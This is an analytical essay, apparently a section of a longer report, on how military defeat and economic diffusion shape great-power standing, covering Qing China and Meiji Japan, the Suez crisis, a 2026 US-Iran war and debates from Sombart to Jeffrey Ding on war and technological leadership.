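Chinese officers watched the same war with similar alarm. Iraq's army had many Soviet and Chinese weapons like their own, and some Chinese analysts had expected the Americans to get stuck in a long ground war. In January 1993 the leadership adopted a new military strategy of preparing the armed forces for local wars under "high-technology conditions".

The political scientist Taylor Fravel argues in *Active Defense* (2019) that the Gulf War prompted this change because it showed how the conduct of war had shifted. He adds that the change had to wait until the Communist Party had overcome the divisions that followed the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, because a divided leadership could not agree on what to do.

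China bought fighters, submarines, destroyers and air-defence missiles from Russia in the 1990s while it learned to make its own. It also cut hundreds of thousands of troops and built missiles that could threaten American bases and aircraft carriers. Its official military budget grew by about 10% or more in almost every year until 2015. American pressure kept the effort going, especially in 1996, when the United States sent two carrier groups towards Taiwan during a crisis. Rhodes writes that by 2020 China's navy could train its own people and build its own ships and advanced weapons.

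Chinese officers also used the much older defeat at the Yalu to justify the programme. In 2014 the navy's commander, Admiral Wu Shengli, told his officers to study it. According to Rhodes, recent Chinese writers blame the Qing for neglecting the sea, for weak institutions and for corruption. These lessons suit current policy, and senior officers were practically required to warn about corruption in 2014, so the lessons are better evidence of how China's navy sees itself than of what happened in 1894.

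China could respond to the Gulf War more easily than the Soviet Union could have. Its economy was growing fast, so it could spend much more on weapons without devoting a larger share of national income to them. The Soviet economy was stagnant, and the military already consumed roughly 15 per cent or more of it.

### Why reform succeeded in some states and failed in others

Defeat often led to reform, as in Prussia after Jena, Russia after 1856 and again after 1905, France after 1871 and China after 1895, but the results varied greatly. The tendency of defeated economies to recover, known as the phoenix factor, cannot explain this variation because it is little help in predicting whether a government will survive long enough to benefit.

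The contrast between China and Japan has attracted the most research. Both faced Western gunboats in the mid-nineteenth century. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, note that China looked like the better candidate for reform because it had a central bureaucracy, while Japan was a patchwork of feudal domains. They attribute Japan's centralisation and China's decentralisation to each country's size and the direction of the threats it faced. Japan, an island state of moderate size, could defend itself best by pooling its resources under one government. China had to guard its southern coast against European navies and its north-western frontier, thousands of kilometres away, against Russia. One centre could not easily manage both, so the court let provincial governors raise their own armies and money.

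In *Asia's little divergence*, Sng and Moriguchi (2014) trace part of the difference to before 1850. The larger the territory, the harder it was for a ruler to watch officials and stop them from extorting money from taxpayers. Chinese emperors responded by keeping taxes low and government small, which left them little money for reform when they needed it.

The scope of the reforms differed too. China's self-strengthening concentrated on weapons and the industries that made them. Japan also changed its system of land ownership, made schooling compulsory and built a national railway network. In China a crowd's hostility could still stop a project, and the authorities tore up the country's first working railway in 1877. Japan's government also met considerable popular resistance but overcame it.

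An older explanation, which many observers accepted after 1895, some of them Chinese, is that Chinese culture was incompatible with modern science. Elman's evidence counts against this. European and Japanese observers considered China's main arsenal and shipyard more advanced than Japan's chief dockyard until the 1880s, and Japan bought scientific books in Chinese translation. After the defeat, people on both sides judged the previous thirty years by its result and forgot how well China had been doing. Koyama, reviewing Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence*, points out that China also had leaders who wanted development, such as Li Hongzhang, who built the Beiyang Fleet. Koyama credits Japan's success partly to foundations laid before 1868. The explanations based on territory and taxation are more convincing, although they rest mainly on two countries that differed in many other ways.

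Indemnities and access to credit also affected what a defeated country could do next. France owed Germany five billion francs after 1871, borrowed it easily and finished paying ahead of schedule. China owed Japan more than two years of its central government's revenue, and had to borrow from foreign banks on terms that gave them a claim on its customs income. The payments helped Japan industrialise, which widened the gap between the two countries.

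Reform could bring down the government that attempted it. From 1901 the Qing court adopted political, military and educational changes like Japan's. In 1911 soldiers of its new army mutinied in Wuchang, and the provinces, which had gained power since the 1850s, declared independence one after another. The dynasty fell sixteen or seventeen years after its defeat by Japan, and its choices in those years probably contributed at least as much to its fall as the guns at the Battle of the Yalu. In the Soviet Union, Gorbachev's elections likewise weakened the central government by giving the leaders of the republics a claim to rule that it lacked.

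## Whether a better-armed power can lose its standing: Suez in 1956 and Iran in 2026

A country can also have better weapons than its enemy and still come out of a war with less influence. This happened to Britain in Egypt in 1956, and since the spring of 2026 commentators have debated whether it is happening to the United States in its war with Iran. A forecaster who watched only for defeats caused by inferior technology would miss this kind of loss.

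### The canal and the pound

On 26 July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, Britain's main route for oil from the Gulf. Britain, France and Israel secretly planned an attack. Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October, and two days later British and French aircraft began destroying the Egyptian air force. British and French troops landed at Port Said, at the canal's northern end, on 5 and 6 November. They took the town and were moving south, and the Egyptian army could not have stopped them, but the British cabinet agreed to a ceasefire on the 6th.

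Money was a large part of the reason, as the International Monetary Fund's historian explains (Boughton 2001, *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*). Britain had fixed the pound at $2.80, so whenever investors sold pounds, the Bank of England had to buy them with its dollar reserves. It tried to keep at least $2 billion, because it thought markets would take anything less as a sign that the pound was about to fall. The reserves shrank slowly through October and much faster once the attack began.

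Harold Macmillan, the chancellor, had counted on American help, but President Eisenhower opposed the attack. According to Defence in Depth's *The Significance of Suez 1956* (2016), Eisenhower asked his advisers on 1 November how he could support Britain and France if it meant losing "the whole Arab world". The American treasury secretary, George Humphrey, held back support even after the ceasefire. He wanted the troops out of Egypt, and said that help would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Britain also needed American backing to get a large loan from the IMF.

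Just before Macmillan had to announce on 4 December that the reserves had fallen below $2 billion, the cabinet gave in and promised to withdraw by 22 December. On 3 December Humphrey abruptly proposed that Britain borrow $561 million from the IMF at once, with the right to borrow another $739 million. The IMF's rules forbade lending to cover a large and sustained flight of capital, but its board approved the package within days, with only Egypt abstaining. The run on the pound ended, and in April 1957 Egypt reopened the canal under its own control.

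Britain was solvent. It earned more abroad than it spent in both 1956 and 1957, and Boughton considers its economic policies reasonably sound. But it needed dollars quickly, and the one government that could supply them opposed the war.

### Whether Suez caused Britain's decline

*The Suez Dispute and the Death of Empire* (2016), an article by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, gives the traditional view that Suez signalled the end of the British Empire and immediately lost Britain its great-power status. Historians including Keith Kyle and Scott Lucas give the crisis a large part in Britain's decline. It ended Prime Minister Anthony Eden's career and left Nasser the leading figure in the Arab world, even though his forces had lost the battle.

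The historian George Peden disagrees. In *Suez and Britain's Decline as a World Power* (2012), he argues that the crisis "merely confirmed" Britain's dependence on the United States and did no lasting harm to relations between them. Eden had acted against the accepted view among his officials, and the Treasury already knew how weak the pound was. Ministers had started to review Britain's defence policy in March 1956, four months before Nasser took the canal.

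Suez did not change British policy quickly either. Peden finds that the Foreign Office and the departments responsible for the colonies and the Commonwealth were slow to accept a smaller world role. They began to accept one only from 1959, when the Treasury argued that high defence spending was harming the economy and that Britain's population was growing too slowly to keep up with its rivals'. By 1970 Britain had about 56 million people, while the European Economic Community had 188 million, the United States 203 million and the Soviet Union 242 million.

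Peden's argument is stronger, because much of his evidence dates from before the crisis. Without Suez, Britain would almost certainly have given up most of its empire within a generation. It had left India in 1947, and by September 1956 it had set a date for Ghana's independence. Even after Suez, it kept forces in the Gulf until 1971. The crisis probably did more to hasten change in the Middle East, where it made Britain's Arab allies look like friends of a failed invader.

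World leadership had already passed from Britain to the United States by 1947, so Suez cannot mark that change. Nine years later, the crisis showed the public how far the balance had shifted.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026), President Trump's stated aims were to destroy Iran's ballistic missile capabilities and navy, end its support for armed groups abroad and keep it from ever getting a nuclear weapon. He also called on Iranians to overthrow their government. The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

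American forces could find and hit targets very fast. Newsweek reported in November 2026 (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that Maven, an AI targeting system, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. An American strike also killed at least 175 people at an elementary school. Press reports citing American officials have blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

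Iran could not match this firepower, but it could disrupt the oil trade without doing so. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states' oil facilities and airports. It also attacked merchant ships and laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. Tanker traffic almost stopped, and the price of oil peaked at $126 a barrel. The United States responded in April by blockading Iran's ports.

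Pakistan arranged a ceasefire in early April. On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could immediately sell its oil freely, which AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) called "a major concession from Washington". The truce broke down on 8 July after Iranian attacks on ships, and the United States soon resumed its blockade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Iran Deal May Be Over* concludes from the collapse that Iran's main priority was control of the strait. The sixty days for negotiating a final agreement ran out on 17 August. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts since February, both of which had produced only pauses.

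There was still no settlement on 6 December. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks and strikes that continued less intensely than in the first weeks. British maritime authorities had recorded six incidents involving tankers in three days and classed five as attacks. On 4 December an American F-16 went down over the strait, apparently shot at by another American aircraft.

Sources disagree about how far the strait is closed. An Iranian naval commander quoted in Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) said that traffic had dropped from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day, which would be a fall of about 95 per cent. But he had an obvious interest in exaggerating, and preliminary estimates for October put oil flows through the strait at 82 per cent of their pre-war level.

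Iran has suffered far more than the United States. Human rights monitors have documented 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran. In September, the Council on Foreign Relations put the number of American service members who had died at thirteen. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 27, 2026* (2026) describes fuel shortages and hyperinflation. Still, the United States has not secured its main political aims, and shipping in the Gulf is less safe than before the war.

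### The argument over an American Suez

In a 2010 essay for the website TomDispatch, the historian Alfred McCoy imagined something like this war. He argued that declining empires are prone to "micro-militarism", small, reckless wars that are meant to restore their prestige but speed up their fall. His examples included Athens's expedition to Sicily and Britain's attack on Egypt. One of his scenarios for the United States ends with American raids on oil ports in the Persian Gulf, in which commentators around the world call the raids "America's Suez".

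McCoy was right about the place and the phrase, though he set the scene in 2014. His general rule is less reliable. States at the height of their power also start foolish wars, as the United States did in Vietnam, so a foolish war is weak evidence that a state is declining.

Hamzawy (2026), in *The Iran War Shows the Limits of U.S. Power*, compares Suez with the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Iran. He argues that in each case a power with far better forces could not turn military success into a lasting political result. He thinks the Iran war has damaged America's legitimacy as a global leader. But he doubts it is a "Suez moment", because the United States still has great military, economic and technological advantages and many allies, and has not suffered a decisive defeat.

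In *Is the Iran War America's Suez or Its Gallipoli?*, the economist Yanis Varoufakis (2026) rejects the comparison on financial grounds. He points out that the United States, unlike Britain in 1956, does not need Gulf oil to keep its petrol stations open. Other countries must earn about $1 trillion a year to buy oil from one another, and the world owes some $100 trillion in dollar debts. These purchases and debts keep up demand for dollars, which only the United States can print.

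He also says that Suez confirmed Britain's bankruptcy, but Boughton describes Britain as solvent but short of dollars. His argument works better without that claim. Washington could stop the British by withholding dollars, and no foreign government can stop Washington that way.

Varoufakis prefers to compare the war to Gallipoli, where the British Empire underestimated the Ottomans in 1915 and its landings failed. He expects the war to encourage slower changes, such as Pakistan's move from oil to Chinese solar panels and the growth of payment systems outside American control. The comparison suggests a better outcome for the United States than he may intend, because Britain went on to win the First World War and its empire reached its largest size soon afterwards.

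Other writers think the war has already changed America's position. Tanya Goudsouzian and Ibrahim al-Marashi argued in *The National Interest* in September that hegemons rarely fall in one battle. Their article, available in Chinese as 参考消息's *就美国而言，这三场战争具有决定性意义* (2026), describes the 1991 Gulf War as the high point of American power in the region, the 2003 invasion of Iraq as exposing its limits, and the Iran war as the moment when America's closest partners began to prepare for what comes next. Takeshi Kawanami, Washington bureau chief of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, went further in a commentary summarised in 凤凰网's *日媒：攻击伊朗半年，美国正推倒自己的霸权* (2026), suggesting that later generations may regard the war's first six months as the turning point that ended American leadership.

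After the first truce began, Michael Froman, head of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought it was too early to judge whether the United States had gained from the fighting. That is still the safest answer because the war has not ended.

Chinese strategists are divided as well. Wu (2026), in *American Power*, describes a renewed debate in China over whether American power is declining and whether the decline is irreversible. For economic evidence, he points to old infrastructure, weak manufacturing, federal debt and China's progress in batteries, solar panels and robots. If he is right about these causes, a victory over Iran would not have removed them.

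In *The End of Primacy Without Pain*, the historian Stephen Wertheim (2026) looks for the cause in American politics. He argues that since the 1990s voters have accepted their country's dominance on the understanding that it would involve little sacrifice. Many foreign-policy experts now see grave threats from several countries at once. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended raising defence spending from about 3 per cent of GDP to Cold War levels, which ranged from 5 to 17 per cent. It said this would require higher taxes and cuts to social programmes. Wertheim doubts that the public will agree. On his account, the United States could give up some of its commitments without having lost a war.

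### What would show that the change is lasting

Four kinds of evidence could help to distinguish a passing setback from a transition.

| Evidence | Setback | Lasting transition |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | Allies protest and seek additional partners | Allies replace American protection with another power's or their own |
| Bases | Hosts limit what American forces may do | Several hosts expel them and do not invite them back |
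| Reserve currencies | Central banks sell some dollars, then stop | They keep moving into other currencies for years |
| Military spending | The United States rebuilds its stocks | Rivals outspend it and it does not respond |

Alliances have changed the most so far. In August Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan announced a joint defence agreement, and 参考消息 reports that Spain resisted American pressure over the war and reopened its embassy in Tehran. But the former Iranian diplomat Mehrdad Khonsari, quoted in the same article, says that the Gulf states are hedging rather than changing sides. Kawanami also mentions Spain's choice of a European fighter over the American F-35, but this is weak evidence of the war's effect because Spain had already turned away from the F-35 in August 2025.

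Some Gulf governments now wonder whether American bases protect them or make them targets. Kawanami thinks that Oman, the first Gulf state to let American forces use its bases, is moving towards Iran. Opinion in the Gulf has changed more than American access to bases has, and American aircraft were still flying from the region in December.

The financial evidence is hard to interpret. According to 凤凰网, long-term American interest rates rose from 3.9 to 4.7 per cent in the first six months of the war. Investors may be losing trust in the United States, but higher oil prices and heavy government borrowing would also push rates up. The dollar's share of central bank reserves had already fallen from about 70 per cent around 2000 to under 60 per cent in 2025, so only a faster fall would suggest that the war had made a difference. Varoufakis also notes that several countries experimenting with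 other payment systems have increased their dollar reserves.

Kawanami reports that the American share of world military spending has fallen from 44 per cent in 2003 to about 35 per cent. Most of that decline came before the war. The decline also makes the danger look greater than it is, because the American share falls when Germany or Japan spends more as well as when China does.

The shortage of missiles is more worrying. According to Kawanami, stocks of Patriot air-defence missiles are down by 60 per cent and will take three years to rebuild. If rebuilding means returning to the pre-war level, the first six months of fighting reduced the stock six times as fast as factories can restore it. A power with superior missiles could still run short of them in a second war.

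### The recovery after Vietnam

The same four kinds of evidence would have misled an observer after the Vietnam War. The United States had far more firepower than its enemy, but it withdrew its troops in 1973, and North Vietnam captured Saigon in April 1975. Hamzawy argues that the United States was defeated because the American public stopped supporting the war, and that the North Vietnamese could wait for this to happen because they were willing to bear terrible losses.

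American forces left their bases in Thailand in 1976, and the regional alliance SEATO dissolved the next year. American military spending fell from about 9 per cent of GDP in 1968 to under 5 per cent in 1979. In 1978 the US Treasury announced it would borrow German marks and Swiss francs to support the weak dollar. All four indicators pointed to decline, but sixteen years after the fall of Saigon the United States had won the Gulf War and the Soviet Union was breaking up.

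Several things made the recovery possible. The most important alliances, with Western Europe and Japan, survived. The army ended conscription and rebuilt its training. Better relations with China put pressure on the Soviet Union. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 then helped persuade Americans to spend more on defence, which fits Schenoni's idea that a new threat can return state-builders to power after a defeat.

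Kawanami argues that the United States could absorb defeat in Vietnam because its overall strength was overwhelming, and that this is no longer true. He notes that the American share of world output has fallen from 42 per cent in 1960 to 26 per cent now. But 1960 is the wrong year for the comparison. The share was already below 30 per cent when Saigon fell, so the American economy was not much more dominant then than it is today.

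The biggest change since the Vietnam War is in America's main rival. The Soviet economy was stagnating by the late 1970s, while China's is still growing and is larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy ever was. The United States had more than a decade to recover from Vietnam while its main rival weakened, and it cannot count on that again.

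## Whether war or peacetime growth produces technological leadership

The United States recovered from Vietnam partly because its economy kept growing while the Soviet economy stagnated. If a country's technological lead comes from peacetime growth like this, losing a war may do little to weaken it, but battlefield results matter more if the lead comes from fighting wars or preparing for them. Economists and historians have argued about the source of technological leadership since before the First World War.

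### Sombart and Nef

The German economist Werner Sombart argued in *Krieg und Kapitalismus* ("War and Capitalism", 1913) that without war, capitalism "would simply not exist" (translated in Diebolt, Diebolt and Mishra, *Werner Sombart and the Deep Origins of Creative Destruction*, 2026). He was reversing the Marxist question of how far capitalism caused war.

Sombart agreed that war destroyed wealth, but argued that it also won colonies and that governments, to pay for it, developed taxes, credit and large administrations that later helped business. His most specific argument was that shipbuilders and metalworkers supplying the armed forces used so much of Europe's wood that it ran short, which pushed industry towards coal. Ironmasters learned to smelt with coke, which is coal baked to remove its impurities, and Sombart believed this made all the industrial growth of the nineteenth century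 possible.

The weak point is how much of the demand for wood he attributes to the military. Households, brewers and glassmakers burned wood too. In 1709 Abraham Darby became the first English ironmaster to smelt with coke successfully over a long period, and he used the iron mainly for cooking pots. England also had plenty of cheap coal near the surface, which had nothing to do with war.

In *War and Human Progress* (1950), the American economic historian John Nef argued nearly the opposite, that industry advanced most in peace and that war mainly used up the results. His best example was England, which escaped most of the fighting on the continent between about 1540 and 1640. In that century its industries turned to coal on a scale unknown elsewhere.

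The economic historian Joel Mokyr endorsed Nef's conclusion in 1990 (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013). He wrote that the most warlike states of the century before the Industrial Revolution were Charles XII's Sweden, Louis XIV's France and Frederick the Great's Prussia, and that none gained much technology from its expensive wars. He also insisted on subtracting the costs of war from any benefits. The economist John Quiggin makes a similar point in *War and Technological Progress* (2015) about opportunity cost, meaning what the same money and scientists could have achieved if governments had not used them for war.

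Mokyr's list omits the awkward case of Britain, which fought in most of the major European wars between 1689 and 1815 and industrialised first. But it fought mostly overseas, so its workshops avoided the damage that armies did in Germany. Frequent war abroad was evidently compatible with industrial growth, which is less than Sombart claimed but more than Nef's argument would suggest.

Both men also had reasons to want their conclusions to be true. Sombart published an openly nationalist book during the First World War. A critic in The New York Review of Books complained that Nef always tried to show that things he thought good, such as peace and Christianity, had also been historically effective.

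### Military money and American technology

Nef's best evidence comes from centuries when armies bought few things that required organised research. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan looked at a later period and, with what he called "considerable reluctance", reached a conclusion closer to Sombart's. He studied six *general-purpose technologies*, which improve steadily and find uses across most of an economy: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. The American armed forces or related agencies had paid for much of the early development of each.

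Computing is the strongest case. The US Army funded ENIAC, the first all-purpose electronic digital computer, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1946. The Korean War led IBM to enter the market for commercial computers. Bell Laboratories, part of a telephone company, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better communications equipment, but by 1953 the army was paying for about half of its transistor development. As late as 1960, defence-related buyers accounted for almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales. They also wanted more than one supplier for each component, which helped new firms enter the industry.

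Military buyers can sustain a product while it is too expensive for anyone else. Suppose a component costs $100 after the first 1,000 units, and each doubling of total output cuts the cost by a fifth. Civilian customers will pay at most $33. The cost reaches that level after five doublings, at 32,000 units, so someone else has to buy the first 32,000. In this example, a military order creates a civilian industry that might otherwise have been delayed for years.

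The same power can lock a technology into a form that suits the military. In 1950 the US Navy chose a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, for its first nuclear submarine. That decision led directly to the design of the civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and light-water reactors became the industry standard. By the end of the 1970s, safety, health and environmental concerns had stopped the expansion of American nuclear power. By contrast, electricity, the classic general-purpose technology, developed entirely in the private sector.

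Ruttan concludes that all these industries would have developed substantially later without military support, but he has no comparison that would show how much later. A review article in the *Economics of Peace and Security Journal* criticizes him for covering only the post-war United States and for research too casual to support his conclusions. The criticism is fair for the argument about economic growth as a whole, but less damaging for computing and semiconductors, where the spending was so large.

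### War, the threat of war and military spending

Few of the examples in Ruttan's book depended on fighting, despite its title. The atomic bomb project and ENIAC began during the Second World War, but the later projects responded to the threat of war. IBM's first fully transistorised commercial computer owed much to SAGE, an air-defence network that the US Air Force built in case of a Soviet attack. The internet grew out of ARPANET, which a Defense Department research agency established in the late 1960s. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 led to the creation of NASA.

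Military spending can also matter when no particular threat explains the result. Boeing could develop the 707 airliner because it had won an Air Force contract for a tanker aircraft. It developed the 747 from a military transport design that had lost to a rival's.

Neither military threat nor military spending is enough to produce technological leadership. The Soviet Union faced the same Cold War as the United States and spent a larger share of its income on the military, but fell far behind in computers. Japan spent little on its armed forces and became the main rival to the United States in semiconductors.

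Ruttan doubted that military procurement would again produce revolutionary technologies without a major war, because the defence industries and the wider economy had changed. According to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, this raised for him the disturbing question of whether only a major war, or the threat of one, could mobilise enough resources for new general-purpose technologies. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, has since grown mainly in universities and private companies, without such a war. This suggests that commercial demand can now play much of the role that the military played in developing semiconductors.

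### What wartime research left behind

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) provides the best evidence about an actual war. During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a US government agency, paid companies and universities to work on radar, medicines and other urgent problems. This spending was one of the largest public investments in applied research in US history.

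Gross and Sampat collected data on all the inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). They compared *clusters*, each one field of technology in one county, by the share of their wartime patents that the OSRD had funded. This helps separate the effect of the contracts from the general growth of a field or a place.

Suppose a county with radio contracts produced 20 radio patents a year before the war and 60 afterwards. Radio patents doubled in counties without contracts, and the first county's other industries grew no faster than the same industries elsewhere. Its radio inventors would then have produced about 40 patents a year without the contracts, so the estimated effect of the contracts is the other 20.

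Patenting stayed higher in the clusters that received more OSRD support until at least the 1970s, long after the agency had closed. High-technology employment and the founding of new firms also increased. Gross and Sampat attribute the lasting effect mainly to self-reinforcing growth, as inventors and firms gathered where others were already working.

The study is much stronger evidence than a list of famous inventions, but it compares American places with one another. If the contracts drew engineers from Ohio to Massachusetts, the comparison would show a gain for Massachusetts even if the country as a whole gained nothing. The OSRD also sought out capable contractors, who might have pulled ahead anyway, though comparing their patenting before the war can reduce that worry. Most importantly, the war greatly increased American research funding while the country's laboratories stayed out of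 range of the bombing. If the war had been fought over American cities, it might have had the opposite effect.

### Leading sectors and diffusion

Sombart, Nef and Ruttan all asked where new technologies come from. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the rise of great powers depends less on this than on how widely a country uses new technologies. He developed the theory in his doctoral thesis (Ding 2021, *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers*) and then in a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

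The usual view, which is also part of Modelski and Thompson's work on long cycles, is that states fund their rise with the exceptional profits they earn by dominating innovation in *leading sectors*. These are new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the nineteenth. On this view, a state should cultivate its best inventors and keep their discoveries from leaking abroad.

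Ding argues that economic leadership goes instead to the state that best spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. He says such technologies improve steadily, are widely used, and need *complementary innovations*, which are further inventions and changes in working methods that each industry must make for itself. He contrasts the two theories in *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast interview for the European think tank ECIPE.

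| Question | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When does the technology matter most? | Soon after it appears | Often decades later |
| What gives a state its advantage? | Being first to innovate | Adopting the technology widely |
| Where does productivity grow? | In one or a few industries | Across most of the economy |
| Which skills matter most? | Those of the best scientists and inventors | Those of a wide base of ordinary engineers |

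The electric motor shows why the process takes so long. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned the shafts and belts that drove every machine. At first, owners who adopted electricity used motors to drive groups of machines in much the same way. The large gains came only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. According to Ding, electrification took about four decades to raise productivity throughout the American economy.

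Broad adoption of a technology can also add more to national productivity growth than rapid progress in one industry. If an industry makes up 5 per cent of the economy and its productivity grows by 10 per cent a year, it adds 0.5 percentage points to national productivity growth. A technology that raises productivity by only 1 per cent a year in industries making up 80 per cent of the economy adds 0.8 points. But the leading industry would add more, 1 point, if it grew to 10 per cent of the economy and kept improving as fast, so choosing between the theories requires historical evidence.

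The effects of differences in growth rates build up slowly. If two economies start at the same size and one grows a percentage point faster each year, that one will be about 10 per cent larger after a decade and almost 50 per cent larger after forty years.

Ding attributes the faster spread of technology in some countries to their *skill infrastructure*, the education and training that give large numbers of people the engineering knowledge to use a particular technology. He tries to explain only the part of a great power's rise in which technology gave it higher productivity than its rivals, which is a narrower claim than the title of his book suggests. He focuses on productivity because, following Paul Kennedy, he thinks states gain economic leadership first and turn it into military and political influence later.

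### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the two theories by checking the predictions of both against each industrial revolution. He asks when productivity rose, how many industries shared in the growth, and whether the country that pulled ahead had led in inventing new technologies or in adopting them.

The Foundation for American Innovation's review, *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), notes that Britain's productivity and industrial output began their dramatic rise decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame appeared. This timing counts against cotton as the explanation for Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840. Ding gives more weight to iron machinery, which spread through many trades. He attributes that spread more to the number of competent British mechanics, many of whom learned at evening lectures, than to great inventors such as James Watt. He argues against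 cheap coal as an alternative explanation because the Netherlands also had cheap access to coal by the time iron machinery took off, but did not use the machinery as widely.

The second case covers the years from 1870 to the First World War. Germany dominated the chemical industry, especially synthetic dyes, and American students went there for their doctorates. But the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other American schools turned chemical engineering into a general discipline, whose graduates could use the same processes in oil refining, food preservation and many other industries. American manufacturers also widely used machine tools and interchangeable parts. The United States overtook Britain in *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, and Germany never did. This is probably Ding's best case, because Germany had the advantage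 that is decisive according to leading-sector theory.

Japan is the third case. In the 1980s its companies led the world in consumer electronics and were very strong in semiconductors, so leading-sector theory predicts that Japan would overtake the United States, but it did not. American businesses adopted computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of software engineers, and American productivity grew quickly in the 1990s.

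A pattern across three cases could be coincidence, so Ding also compares a larger group of countries to see whether those with better software engineering training adopted computers more widely. In the podcast he cites Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2015), who found that new technology now reaches the leading firms in different countries faster than before, while the gap between those firms and the rest of their own economies has grown. If so, spreading a technology at home has become harder than acquiring it from abroad.

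### Whether foreign threats explain the same cases

Some scholars think that states innovate because they fear foreign enemies. Ding tests this idea in each of his cases and rejects it, according to Diana's *Book Review* (2025). The first two cases support him. Britain and France fought each other for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, so the wars do not easily explain why Britain pulled ahead. Before 1914, Germany had strong rivals on two borders and the United States had none, yet the United States, not Germany, passed Britain.

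The third case is less clear. The United States faced the Soviet Union while Japan lived under American protection, and Ruttan's evidence closely ties American computing to the Cold War. The Soviet threat helps explain why Americans built so many early computers, but not why American banks and shops later made better use of them than Japanese ones did.

Ruttan also finds a military origin for the American manufacturing methods in Ding's second case. President Washington proposed public armouries in 1794 because private contractors were corrupt and delivered poor weapons. The armoury at Springfield became an important source of metalworking machines, and the one at Harpers Ferry developed guns with interchangeable parts. Sewing machine makers, and later bicycle makers, brought these methods into civilian industry. If Ding is right about diffusion, the methods began in the armouries, but the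 American advantage came from civilian firms adopting and using them over the following decades.

### The reviews of 2025

Five scholars reviewed Ding's book in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). They generally accepted that earlier work had paid too much attention to leading sectors, but raised several serious objections.

Daniel Drezner thinks the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers have begun to measure this early. One method is to collect the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and count how many technical fields they belong to. This helps, although a technology may appear in patents from many fields long before it changes how people in those fields work.

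Drezner also finds the argument "devoid of politics". Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which institutions make diffusion succeed, since without that detail there is a risk of inferring good institutions from good results. They add that governments sometimes block diffusion, and ask whether wars might be needed to start it. Ding concedes that he has not specified the institutions. He says their form changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees, while their function of widening engineering knowledge stayed the same. He suggests that decentralised systems may adapt better to new skills, but leaves this for others to test.

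Another reviewer, the historian Victor Seow, points out that spreading a technology is not the same as maintaining it, and that governments may exaggerate how widely it is used. Ding made a similar point in the podcast, saying that some Chinese hospitals' announcements that they had adopted the AI model DeepSeek were publicity stunts.

David Kang objects that Japan could never have matched the American economy because its population was too small, whereas China, with four times as many people as the United States, needs only a quarter of American output per head to match it. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close. In the early 1990s, its output reached about 85 per cent of the American level per head and 71 per cent in total.

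These two figures cannot be based on the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85 per cent of American output per head, its total output would have been a little over 40 per cent of America's. The 71 per cent figure is higher because the yen was very strong. Kang is therefore right that Japan was unlikely to become the larger economy, however well it used computers. Ding's explanation still holds for productivity, where Japan could have taken the lead but did not. The case is good evidence about productivity but much weaker evidence about who leads the international system.

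Ding applies the theory to AI and expects the United States to keep its advantage. He counts 159 American universities that meet a low minimum standard for training AI engineers, and 29 in China. He dates the technology from 2012, when a deep-learning system won an important image-recognition contest, and in 2025 he did not expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI fastest. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies by driving its own diffusion. If AI systems can do much of the engineering needed to install them, diffusion could take much less than forty years and the number of trained engineers would matter less. The university counts are also weak evidence of how fast armed forces will adopt AI.

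### What a battle could still reveal

Drezner observes that, if Ding is right, transitions begin decades before they occur. This is a problem for the forecast's third premise, that a leading power loses its leadership when it loses a war because of inferior technology. In Ding's account, the leader has already been losing its economic advantage for many years, in factories, offices and engineering schools. A defeat might reveal that loss or hasten its political effects, but it would not be the main cause.

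Economic leadership does not by itself produce political leadership. Wei and Solingen note that the countries best at spreading technology do not always become hegemons. The two world wars did much to turn American economic leadership into political leadership. A war can therefore affect when an economic leader becomes a political one, and perhaps whether it does.

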